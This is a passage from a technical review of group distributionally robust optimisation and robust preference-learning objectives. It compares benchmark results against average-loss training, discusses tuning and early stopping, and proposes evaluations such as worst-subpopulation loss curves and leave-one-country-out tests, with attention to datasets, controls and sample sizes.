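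| CelebA | Full | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Full | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

After full training, both methods classify at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so minimising the average loss nearly minimises the worst-group loss too. The network classifies the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly by memorising them, which doesn't help it classify new ones. The Waterbirds dataset is still a partial exception, because group DRO gains 17 points there despite a perfect fit to the training data. The group weights may have influenced what the network learned before the losses approached zero.

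When training stops early, the network can't fit every training example. With average-loss training, the errors fall mostly on the small groups. On CelebA, training accuracy on the worst group is 14% with average-loss training and 85% with group DRO. A strong penalty on large network weights has a similar effect on the two image tasks.

But this regularisation also makes average-loss training much worse for small groups, so comparing the two methods under identical settings overstates the benefit of group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping leads average-loss training by 79 points when the latter also stops early, but by only 26 points when it is trained fully.

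Even with a strong penalty, accuracy drops by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, their best value, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rises from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy falls from 96.6% to 93.7%.

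GR-DPO could fail in the same way as group DRO did after full training. If each prompt occurs only once in a preference dataset, no two pairs contradict each other, so a large model can memorise every label and push every loss towards zero. Jian and Yang's group-only variant of TPO barely changed accuracy on the worst cluster, which would be expected if training had already fitted all six clusters. Checking the training loss on each cluster would show whether this had happened.

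### A stronger baseline

A developer who can balance the groups beforehand may not need to change the weights during training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried two ways of balancing them. One samples the groups equally often, and the other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images.

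They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data for the first five columns of figures, and by average accuracy for the last column.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, settings chosen by average accuracy |
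|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

When settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy, group DRO beats discarding data by an average of 1.7 points across the four datasets, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, discarding data is ahead by an average of 0.9 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because few of its sentences contain a negation word, so the misleading feature is a mild problem and balancing the groups does more harm than good. Group DRO can adjust its weights to the size of the problem.

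The average-loss baseline also improved a great deal. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO led it by 41 points on CelebA and 28 on Waterbirds. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the leads are 7 and 2 points, probably because they searched over more settings, including the learning rate and batch size. Only the MultiNLI lead is almost unchanged, at 10 points instead of 11. A weak baseline can therefore account for most of a robust method's apparent benefit. That is also the main worry about KLDPO's 19-point lead over DPO in mathematics.

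### Unseen groups

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all but one domain, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried the same number of random settings for each of nine methods and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

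They also fixed the rule for choosing settings in advance. The table gives the results under three rules. The rule that uses the test domain is included only as a reference point, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid test. Colored MNIST is shown separately because it is the only one of the seven datasets where the domain changes which label goes with an image.

| Data used to choose settings | Average-loss, mean | Group DRO, mean | Average-loss, Colored MNIST | Group DRO, Colored MNIST |
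|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 61.2 |

Group DRO has a lower mean than average-loss training under every rule. Under the first rule the gap is 1.5 points, of which 1.1 come from DomainNet, where Group DRO does worst. The two methods score almost the same on the other six datasets. None of the other seven methods beats average-loss training by more than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's average-loss networks outperformed all previously published results, which they attribute partly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that the same techniques might also improve other methods.

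*WILDS* reports similar results under more realistic shifts. Koh and colleagues use a different measure for each dataset, so the scores below are comparable only within a row. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Dataset | Test groups | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals) | New cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
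| RxRx1 (cells) | New laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | New molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | New places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| FMoW (land use) | Known regions in later years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (wealth) | New countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | New reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code completion) | New code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |
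| CivilComments (toxicity) | Known demographic groups | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Average-loss training scores higher than group DRO on all nine datasets whose test domains don't occur in training. Group DRO scores higher only on CivilComments, where every test group also occurs in training. Some of the differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs, which is 6 or 7 points on Camelyon17. But group DRO scores 7 points lower on iWildCam and RxRx1, where the variation between runs is much smaller than that.

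The Amazon dataset is the closest to preference learning because its groups are people. A model predicts ratings from review text and is scored on its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With average-loss training, that accuracy is 53.8%, compared with 71.9% over all reviews. Koh and colleagues report a similar gap for reviewers who were in the training data, so the cause is that some people's ratings are hard to predict. Giving extra weight to the hardest training groups did not help with new reviewers.

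A group can have the highest loss simply because its data are noisy. Koh and colleagues studied models that predicted which pedestrians had a weapon, among those the New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying one. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who accounted for more than 90% of the stops. Training only on those groups did not reduce the disparity, and Koh and colleagues suspect that the groups' records are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Group DRO would keep adding weight to such a group without improving its predictions.

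Noise of this kind can also hurt a new group in preference learning. Suppose two equally large groups both prefer the short stain answer, but annotators in one of them click the wrong button 30% of the time. The careless group always has the higher loss, so worst-case training minimises that loss and reaches a margin of 0.85, while average-loss training reaches 1.73. A new group of careful annotators who also prefer the short answer then has a loss of 0.36 with worst-case training and 0.16 with average-loss training.

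### Choosing the settings

In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the rule for choosing settings mattered more than the training objective. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered group DRO's mean from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that average-loss training reached with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. Discarding examples did best when settings were chosen by average accuracy, probably because it depends less on careful tuning. It lost 1.5 points when the weight penalty was weak and training didn't stop early, while group DRO lost 10.3. Jian and Yang chose TPO's settings by average accuracy, so they may have missed some of its benefit for the worst cluster.

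Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data, which a developer may not have. To find a substitute, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and, for six of the datasets, tested rules for deciding when to stop training. Compared with a rule that uses the group labels, stopping at the highest average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points, while stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, such as "blond" or "not blond", lowers it by only 1.8 points. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, the drops are 30.9 and 0.4 points.

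Preference data have no such classes, because the order in which a dataset lists the two responses is arbitrary. A developer could instead look at accuracy on pairs where the preferred response has some visible feature, such as being shorter. That would help only if the people the model serves badly tend to choose such responses.

Without group labels, developers can also choose a model by its worst-case loss, such as the mean loss on the worst 20% of examples. *Contextures* (2025) reports that choosing a model without worst-group accuracy is extremely hard, partly because this loss is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, but lowering it doesn't necessarily lower the worst group's loss. Suppose a small group makes up 20% of the data. Model A has a loss of 2.0 on a fifth of the examples in every group and 0 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 1.0 on the entire small group and 0 elsewhere.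 The mean loss on the worst 20% is 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, so a developer would choose B, even though the worst group's loss is 1.0 under B and only 0.4 under A.

Even worst-group accuracy on known groups may be the wrong basis for choosing settings when the test groups are unseen. An alternative is to choose settings by their results on a third set of groups, absent from both the training and test data. Koh and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as using new examples from the training groups. On DomainBed, leaving out one training domain at a time worked worse than using new examples from the training domains. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so reserving one for testing and another for choosing settings leaves one for training. The iWildCam dataset has 323 cameras, enough to set some aside for validation.

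### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Even worst-group accuracy can be misleading. Yang and colleagues found that it rises with accuracy on a test set with balanced groups, but that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 50 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Its accuracy is 50% on the ill and 99% on the healthy, and its precision is 83%. Another model is 85% accurate on both groups, but raises 135 false alarms, so its precision is 39%. The second model has much better worst-group accuracy, but a doctor who treated everyone it flagged would mostly treat healthy people.

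In preference learning, the order of the responses is arbitrary, so this trade-off doesn't arise. But worst-group preference accuracy also omits things a developer may need to know, such as whether a margin of 2 means that 88% of people in the group prefer the higher-scoring response.

### Larger pretrained models

The results so far date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly concern networks that are small by current standards. ResNet-50, the image network in many of these experiments, has about 25 million parameters, and the BERT language model has about 110 million. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining image models on larger and more varied datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy. A large pretrained model may therefore be more accurate on small groups whatever the fine-tuning objective, which would leave less for a robust objective to improve.

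Recent work with a large language model favours group DRO more, at least for known groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard group DRO gives a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The paper's own method, which puts bounded extra weight on selected groups, reduces the loss per group by a further 34.4% on average. *STaR-DRO* attributes the gains partly to the model's capacity. These results need not conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding, because group DRO fails only once the training losses vanish, and fine-tuning can end well before that.

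But the loss falls in nearly every group, not just the worst ones. That is good for users, though a better optimiser or regulariser would have the same effect. The results are also measured in loss rather than accuracy.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares group DRO with other ways to correct a model that relies on a misleading feature. Group DRO improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets, usually by more than retraining the last layer on a small balanced set, but generally by less than two other methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD. On one version of an artificial dataset of squares, the original model misclassified nearly all the minority examples. Group DRO got about half of them right but lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

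Other current work uses groups that are not populations, such as the levels of problem difficulty in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026). These 2026 studies extend the evidence on known groups to newer models and tasks, but they do not test whether the disappointing results on unseen groups still hold for large pretrained models.

### What carries over to preferences

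In most of these tasks, the correct label doesn't depend on the group. For example, a waterbird pictured on land is still labeled a waterbird, so a perfect network would be 100% accurate on all four Waterbirds groups. Group DRO can therefore make a network much more accurate on the small groups and only slightly less accurate on the others, because improving on one group doesn't require doing worse on another.

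Preference data contain errors of this kind too. If a reward model has learned to favour long responses, it may fail a group that mostly asks questions with short correct answers, even though everyone agrees on those answers. The classification results suggest that group DRO or simple balancing could help there. They are much weaker evidence that these methods would help with office workers and chemistry students, who want different answers to the same question.

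Worst-case training failed to help unseen groups in other tasks even where the correct answer stayed the same across groups, which is discouraging for preference learning. Yang and colleagues also found no gain from balanced training when the test data contained attributes absent from training. Balancing the groups scored 0.4 points below ordinary training, whether they did it while training the network's features or its final classifier.

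WILDS leaves out some tasks in which the same input can have different labels in different groups. Koh and colleagues considered one in which a model predicts where proteins bind to DNA, and the same DNA sequence can have different labels in different cell types. They excluded it partly because they could not train a model that worked for all the cell types at once, even with data from each.

Worst-case training can also help a new group by hedging between training groups, but only when those groups' labels disagree. Colored MNIST is the closest test of this in DomainBed, because a digit's colour predicts its label differently in each domain. Group DRO beat average-loss training there only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using the test domain. But their results are accuracies, so they would not show a benefit that lowered the loss without raising accuracy.

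## What evaluation would test a robust objective directly?

A developer who trains with a robust objective usually claims that the model has a low worst-case loss over the stated ambiguity set, and that it will suit people who contributed no data. Held-out examples from the training groups can test the first claim, but testing the second requires leaving a whole group out of training. A method can pass the first test and fail the second, as group DRO did in image classification. None of the preference-learning experiments described so far tests a model on a group of people left out of its training.

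### The worst loss at each radius

For the first test, take preference pairs that played no part in training or tuning and compute the model's loss on each. Then find the reweighting within the radius that raises the mean loss the most. For a KL ball of radius r and n pairs with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the worst-case loss is

min over τ > 0 of { τr + τ log[ (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) ] }

This is a search over a single number, so it is quick even for many thousands of pairs. Repeating it at many radii gives a curve whose value at radius 0 is the ordinary test loss.

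Suppose a DPO model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of held-out pairs and 2.0 on the other 10%, while a robust model has losses of 0.3 and 1.0 in the same proportions.

| KL radius | Largest possible share of hard pairs | Worst-case loss, DPO | Worst-case loss, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.021 | 17% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.04 | 0.65 |

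The robust model is worse on the original distribution and better beyond a radius of 0.021. This crossing is good evidence that the objective traded average performance for protection against distribution shift. If the robust model led by the same amount at every radius, including 0, it would simply be a better model. The curve has to plot loss rather than preference accuracy, because worst-case accuracy over a KL ball ranks the models the same way at every radius.

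KLDPO trains at a fixed temperature, so the developer has no radius to mark on the curve. They could instead mark the KL divergence of the method's final weights from equal weights, measured on the training pairs.

The calculation is different for other ambiguity sets. For label flips with a radius of ρ, the tester adds TPO's margin penalty to the ordinary test loss. A model with a margin of 2 on every pair has a loss of 0.127 + 2ρ, and one with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.313 + ρ. The second model has the lower loss once ρ exceeds 0.19, although both rank every pair the same way. For shifts in group proportions, the tester needs only each group's mean loss.

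Robustness over a Wasserstein ball is harder to test because the tester has to search for damaging changes to the text. The highest loss found is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a high value can refute a claim of robustness, but a low value may only mean that the search was weak.

Because Jian and Yang limit each kind of shift separately, someone testing TPO can apply the worst label flips to each pair, search for the worst change to each prompt, and then reweight the groups. Raising one limit at a time, with the other two at zero, would also show whether each component lowers the curve for its own shift.

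### Subpopulations instead of single pairs

An evaluation that reweights individual preference pairs to maximize the loss will tend to put more weight on mislabelled pairs. Suppose annotators clicked the wrong button at random on 20% of pairs, and these have a loss of 2.0 while the rest have a loss of 0.1. The worst fifth of the pairs has a mean loss of 2.0, but every country, age group and topic has the same mean loss, 0.48, so no identifiable population is badly served.

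*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids this by letting the tester choose a set of attributes Z, such as the annotator's country and age. The opponent may select a subpopulation only by these attributes, and it must contain at least a share α of the data. The worst-case loss W(α) is the highest mean loss among the subpopulations that meet these conditions.

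Suppose four groups make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the data, with mean losses of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The worst fifth consists of the 10% group and half of the 20% group, so W(20%) = (0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.8. W(50%) is 0.6, and W(100%) is the overall mean, 0.46. If the highest acceptable loss is 0.8, the model is acceptable for every subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the data. Li and colleagues call this size threshold a certificate of robustness.

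Subpopulation size also helps interpret the KL radius. Selecting a share α of the data produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the full data distribution is at most log(1/α). A radius of 0.1 therefore guarantees coverage only for subpopulations that make up at least about 90% of the data. Guaranteeing coverage for any subpopulation that makes up a fifth of the data requires a radius of about 1.61.

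With a few large groups, the tester can calculate W(α) directly from the group means. With many attributes, most combinations have too few pairs for a reliable mean. For this case, Li and colleagues split the data into two parts. They train a model on one part to predict the loss from the attributes, then use it to select the share α of pairs in the other part with the highest predicted losses. They average the predicted losses of the selected pairs and correct for the model's errors by adding the mean difference between their actual and predicted losses. The result is roughly the average actual loss of the selected pairs. They then swap the parts, repeat the procedure, and average the two results.

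A poor prediction model selects the wrong subpopulation, whose true mean loss can't exceed that of the worst one. Apart from sampling error, the estimate will therefore be too low, making the preference model look more robust than it is. Comparing several prediction models and keeping the largest estimate would help, provided the tester measures the loss again on fresh data.

Li and colleagues tested this on four networks that classified land use in satellite images with similar accuracy. They estimated the worst-case curves on images from 2013 or earlier, then checked accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018.

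| Network | Accuracy, old images | Mean loss, old images | Accuracy, new images | Accuracy, new images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, average-loss training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

A developer choosing by mean loss would pick the DenseNet with invariant risk training, which had the lowest accuracy on new images. Using the worst-case curves, they would pick CLIP WiSE-FT, which had the highest. This is encouraging for the first test, but it comes from four networks on one dataset. CLIP was also pretrained on about 400 times as much data as the other networks, and its advantage did not come from a robust objective, so the comparison is only about choosing between finished models.

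In a second experiment, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, the averages did rank the models correctly. A linear model matched more complex ones both on average and on small subpopulations. But for all the models, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average, which the average alone would not have shown.

### Holding some things fixed

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a method that lets the tester fix the distribution of some variables while others change. For preference data, the tester could fix the prompts and responses and let the mix of annotators vary to isolate differences in preference. Fixing the mix of annotators and letting topics vary would isolate prompt shift.

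Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their estimates against a real shift. They evaluated a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 10,000 held-out patients from one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered the test for 23%. The testing rate was also 23% in the 39% subpopulation of the first hospital's data on which the model performed worst, chosen with patient demographics and disease rates held fixed. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subpopulation and well within the 95% confidence interval.

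This agreement is closer than the theory guarantees, because a real hospital need not be the worst case. However, the test used only one other hospital, and both belong to the same network. Subbaswamy and colleagues also stress that reweighting cannot show how a model will perform in situations absent from the data, such as intensive care when the records come from an emergency department. The same limit applies to predicting the preferences of professional cleaners from those of office workers and students.

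Li and colleagues argue that the proof for the estimator by Subbaswamy and colleagues is wrong, because it treats the loss cutoff that defines the worst subpopulation as a separate quantity to estimate. The practical difference may be small, because the worst-case formula is at its minimum at the correct cutoff, so a slight error in the cutoff has almost no effect. A tester could check this by running both groups' estimators on simulated data with a known answer.

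Worst subpopulations can also be unrealistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They propose that the tester instead specify what might change, such as an increase of δ in the log-odds of some attribute, and limit the size of δ.

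In the wine stain example, students make up 10% of the population, with a loss of 2.303 against 0.105 for office workers. Raising the log-odds of being a student by 1 increases their share to 23% and the mean loss from 0.325 to 0.615. Thams and colleagues approximate such changes with a quadratic, which here is

0.325 + 0.198δ + 0.079δ²

The coefficient 0.198 is the covariance between a person's loss and being a student. At δ = 1 the formula gives 0.602, which is close to the true value. At δ = 4 it gives 2.38, which is impossible because it exceeds the students' loss; the true value is 1.99. The approximation is unnecessary with two groups, but it makes the search tractable when dozens of attributes may shift together.

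Thams and colleagues tested a classifier of synthetic face images by searching for the worst shifts in 31 parameters, which controlled how attributes such as baldness and lipstick varied with age and gender. Accuracy was 91.2% originally and averaged 87.4% under the worst shifts they found. A search that reweighted the images directly found milder shifts. True accuracy under those shifts was 88.9%, but the reweighted estimate was 82.1%. The worst of many noisy estimates is often partly a product of the noise, so a tester should use fresh examples to re-estimate the effect of any shift the search finds. Thams and colleagues also warn of false confidence if the specified shifts leave out an important real one.

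### Leaving a group out

The second test does not require the new population to resemble a reweighting of the old one. For a dataset that covers several countries, it could run as follows.

1. Choose a target country and remove all its data from training, from validation and from any reward model that supplies labels.
2. Choose the settings of every method using only the other countries.
3. Train DPO and the robust method on those countries. Train a third model on all countries, keeping the total number of pairs the same.
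4. Compare the three models on pairs from people in the target country whose data none of them used.
5. Repeat for every country.

The model trained on all groups shows how much the target's own data would have helped. If DPO has a preference accuracy of 62%, the robust model 66% and the all-groups model 74%, the robust objective has closed

(66 − 62) / (74 − 62) = 1/3

of the gap. This ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the all-groups model reached only 64%, a lead of a single point would count as half the gap, so the accuracies themselves should come first.

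Training the all-groups model twice, once with DPO and once with the robust objective, would show how much the objective helps the target group when that group's data are in the training set. A method might gain 6 points in this setting and none when the target group's data are absent.

The gap may be missing because the target group wants the same things as everyone else, so its own data add nothing, or because it wants the opposite, so a model that can't tell the groups apart can't serve both. Training a model on the target group alone would distinguish between these cases, because that model would do much better on the group only if preferences conflict.

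Ramesh and colleagues put a group label in the prompt, so a tester has to decide what label to give an unseen group. The options include the group's real name, no label, and the name of the most similar training group. The tester should choose the label before seeing any results and give DPO the same labels.

Choosing settings without using the target country's data takes a lot of computation. With six countries, a tester who makes each one the target in turn, leaves out each of the other five in turn for validation, and tries 20 settings each time needs 600 training runs per method. But a model trained without France and Japan can be used both when France is the target and when Japan is, which halves the number to 300, not counting the final models and any repeats with new random seeds. A tester with less computing power could use one fixed validation country for each target, which takes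 120 runs.

People in different countries also ask different questions. To separate the effect of preferences from that of prompts, the tester should keep some prompts out of training and have both the training groups and the new group judge the same responses to them. Lower accuracy on the new group's judgements would reflect its preferences or noisier judging. A second test on prompts written by the new group would add the effect of prompt shift.

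Preference accuracy also doesn't show what a model writes, so people from the target group should compare the models' own responses. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *PLURAL* for models trained on data from particular countries. They had 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan each compare two models' responses to ten prompts and judge which response was more typical of their country's values. That can differ from the response they would prefer to receive. The prompts came from a pool of 36 on which the models' automatic scores differed most, which makes differences easier to see but probably overstates how often users would notice them. A test of robustness should draw its prompts at random from the group's real prompts.

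### How far away is the new group?

A result for an unseen group is easier to interpret if we know how much that group differs from the training data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such differences between sets of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. Their main measure, MAUVE, sorts text embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more similar sets. They also measured the overlap in short word sequences, how poorly a model trained on one set predicts the other, and how typical the texts in one set are of the other.

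They then fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of users and compared each with an "oracle" trained on data from the target set. GPT-4o judged the responses. They made this comparison for new time periods, for users grouped by how early they joined and how much they wrote, and for regions such as California and Tokyo.

| Shift | MAUVE | Share of comparisons lost to the oracle | Share won |
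|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the whole collection had a MAUVE similarity score of 0.96 with each other. Larger shifts over time came with larger losses. But of the three kinds of shift, the shift between user groups had the most similar prompts, and models still lost almost nine in ten comparisons there. The measured distance between prompts can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will serve a new group.

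The losses across user groups are surprisingly large, and the design may account for part of them. The oracle's training prompts and the test prompts don't overlap, but they come from the same group and may come from the same people. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send near-identical templates, so the oracle may have been trained on requests almost identical to those in the test. In the comparison across time periods, both models also used data from the earliest months, which would make their results more alike. In a preference test, splitting the target group by person would prevent the same user from appearing in both the training and test sets. It would also help to run a placebo comparison, in which two models trained on random samples of the same users should win about equally often.

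The experiment holds out user groups and regions, as the second test requires. However, its models learned from written answers instead of preference pairs, and none used a robust objective. It also defines regional groups by the apparent location of an IP address, which is weak evidence of a person's values.

### Data with identified groups

The second test requires a dataset that records who made each judgement, or at least which group that person belongs to. Ideally, several groups would also have judged the same responses.

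PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the responses, covers 75 countries. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, more than 40% of its participants come from the United States and the United Kingdom, and over 65% are white. Many countries can therefore have only a few participants, so a tester would probably have to combine them into regions.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The candidate responses are deliberately varied, which matters because people can't reveal a disagreement if all the options are similar. The dataset covers five countries, so holding out one for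 testing and another for validation leaves three for training.

PLURAL covers 100 people in each of 20 countries, sampled to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. Its preference pairs are synthetic. Language models turned each person's answers to a values survey into a scenario, a response that fits those answers and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 pairs, all in English. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% using the synthetic pairs, compared with 20% expected by chance. The synthetic pairs keep much of the difference between countries, but some of the difference they show may come from how the language models portray each country rather than from the survey answers.

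GlobalOpinionQA, which Ramesh and colleagues used, and DICES, in which people with recorded demographics judge the safety of chatbot conversations, would need more adaptation.

| Dataset | What people judged | Groups | Same material across people? | Main limit for this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Responses in their own conversations | 75 countries | Not by design | Few participants in many countries |
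| Community Alignment | Varied responses from language models | Five countries | At least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts | Few countries to leave out |
| PLURAL | Survey questions, which models turned into pairs | 20 countries, 100 people each | Same survey, different scenarios | Synthetic pairs |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey questions | Countries | Yes, many questions | Opinions, not choices between responses |
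| DICES | Safety of conversations | Demographic groups | Yes | Ratings, not preference pairs |

Community Alignment looks best for separating preference shift from prompt shift, if enough of its shared prompts have annotators from several countries. PLURAL is better for repeating the test across many countries. A method that did well on both would have stronger support than one that did well on only one, because the two have different weaknesses.

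### Controls

A lead over one DPO run doesn't show that worst-case training caused it. Each of the following comparisons removes one alternative explanation.

| Alternative explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The robust method only keeps margins small | DPO with tuned β, weight penalty and label smoothing |
| DPO trained for too long | DPO with early stopping under the same rule |
| Small groups had too little weight | DPO with equal sampling of groups |
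| The robust method had a larger search | The same number of settings and the same selection rule for every method |
| Group names in the prompt did the work | DPO with the same names |
| Any uneven weighting would have helped | The robust method with group labels shuffled among the pairs |

Shuffling the group labels is an easy check for GR-DPO and the group part of TPO. It keeps every group's size but makes membership random. If a method keeps its lead with shuffled labels, that lead can't come from protecting the real groups.

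*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) suggests that the simpler controls would be hard to beat. It tested several methods on medical predictions for different patient groups, and none consistently improved on ordinary training with the whole dataset. Sampling the groups equally, training on each group separately, or selecting models by their performance on the worst group typically did better than DRO, and did not require tuning DRO's extra settings.

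If the developer selects the robust model by worst-group accuracy and the DPO model by average accuracy, the comparison changes both the training objective and the selection rule. Reporting results for every method under both selection rules would show how much the comparison depends on the rule.

### How many pairs?

At 80% accuracy, 100 independent pairs give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If six groups each had 100 pairs and a true accuracy of 80%, the reported worst-group accuracy would average about 75% even though no group is worse off, because the lowest of six independent normal values is, on average, 1.27 standard errors below the mean. With 900 pairs per group, it would average 78.3%.

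*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) finds that real test data can badly overstate or understate performance on a subgroup by chance. A tester can remove the bias from picking the lowest score by identifying the worst group on half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% takes about 900 pairs per group for each model, if each model is tested on its own independent sample. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Testing both models on the same pairs is more efficient, because only the pairs on which they differ matter. If only the better model is right on 10% of the pairs and only the other model is right on 5%, about 470 pairs per group are enough.

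In the example with scores of 62% and 66%, the 4-point lead has a standard error of 2.3 points with 900 independent pairs per model, so it could easily be chance. Detecting it with the same reliability takes about 2,260 pairs per model. The estimate that one third of the gap has closed is even less certain, because the size of the gap has its own error.

Pairs from the same person are not independent. If each person supplies k pairs and the correlation between a model's errors on any two of them is c, the effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by 1 + (k − 1)c. PLURAL has about 25,000 pairs per country from 100 people, or about 250 each. With an illustrative correlation of 0.05, each country's pairs are equivalent to about 1,860 independent pairs, and collecting more pairs from the same people could not raise that number above 2,000.

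For the same reason, a dataset with many people is better than one with many pairs from each person. To match 900 independent pairs at that correlation, a tester needs 188 people with 6 pairs each or 78 people with 26 each. The first requires 1,125 judgements and the second just over 2,000.

The strength of a claim about new countries in general also depends on the number of countries tested. Suppose a robust model leads DPO by 4, 6, −1, 3, 5 and 1 points when each of six countries is left out of training in turn. The mean lead is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.7. Collecting ten times as many pairs from each country would barely narrow the interval if the true lead varies between countries. The interval is also probably too narrow, since the six training sets overlap heavily and the countries are not a random sample.

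Randomness in training also makes results vary, so the tester should train each method with several random seeds and compare the methods seed by seed on the same data split.

### Reading the results

The table lists the conclusions that different combinations of results would support with both tests and the controls in place. It assumes samples large enough to detect a difference that matters.

| Worst-case loss on held-out examples | Accuracy on unseen groups | What it would show |
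|---|---|---|
| Lower than DPO's at the claimed radius, though not at radius 0 | Higher than for DPO and every control | The objective works as stated and helps new groups like those tested |
| Lower than DPO's at the claimed radius, though not at radius 0 | No higher than for DPO | The objective works as stated, but its protection doesn't reach these groups |
| Lower than DPO's by a similar amount at every radius, including 0 | Higher than for DPO | The model is better in general, with no sign of specific protection against shift |
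| No lower than DPO's | Higher than for DPO | Something other than worst-case protection helps the new groups |
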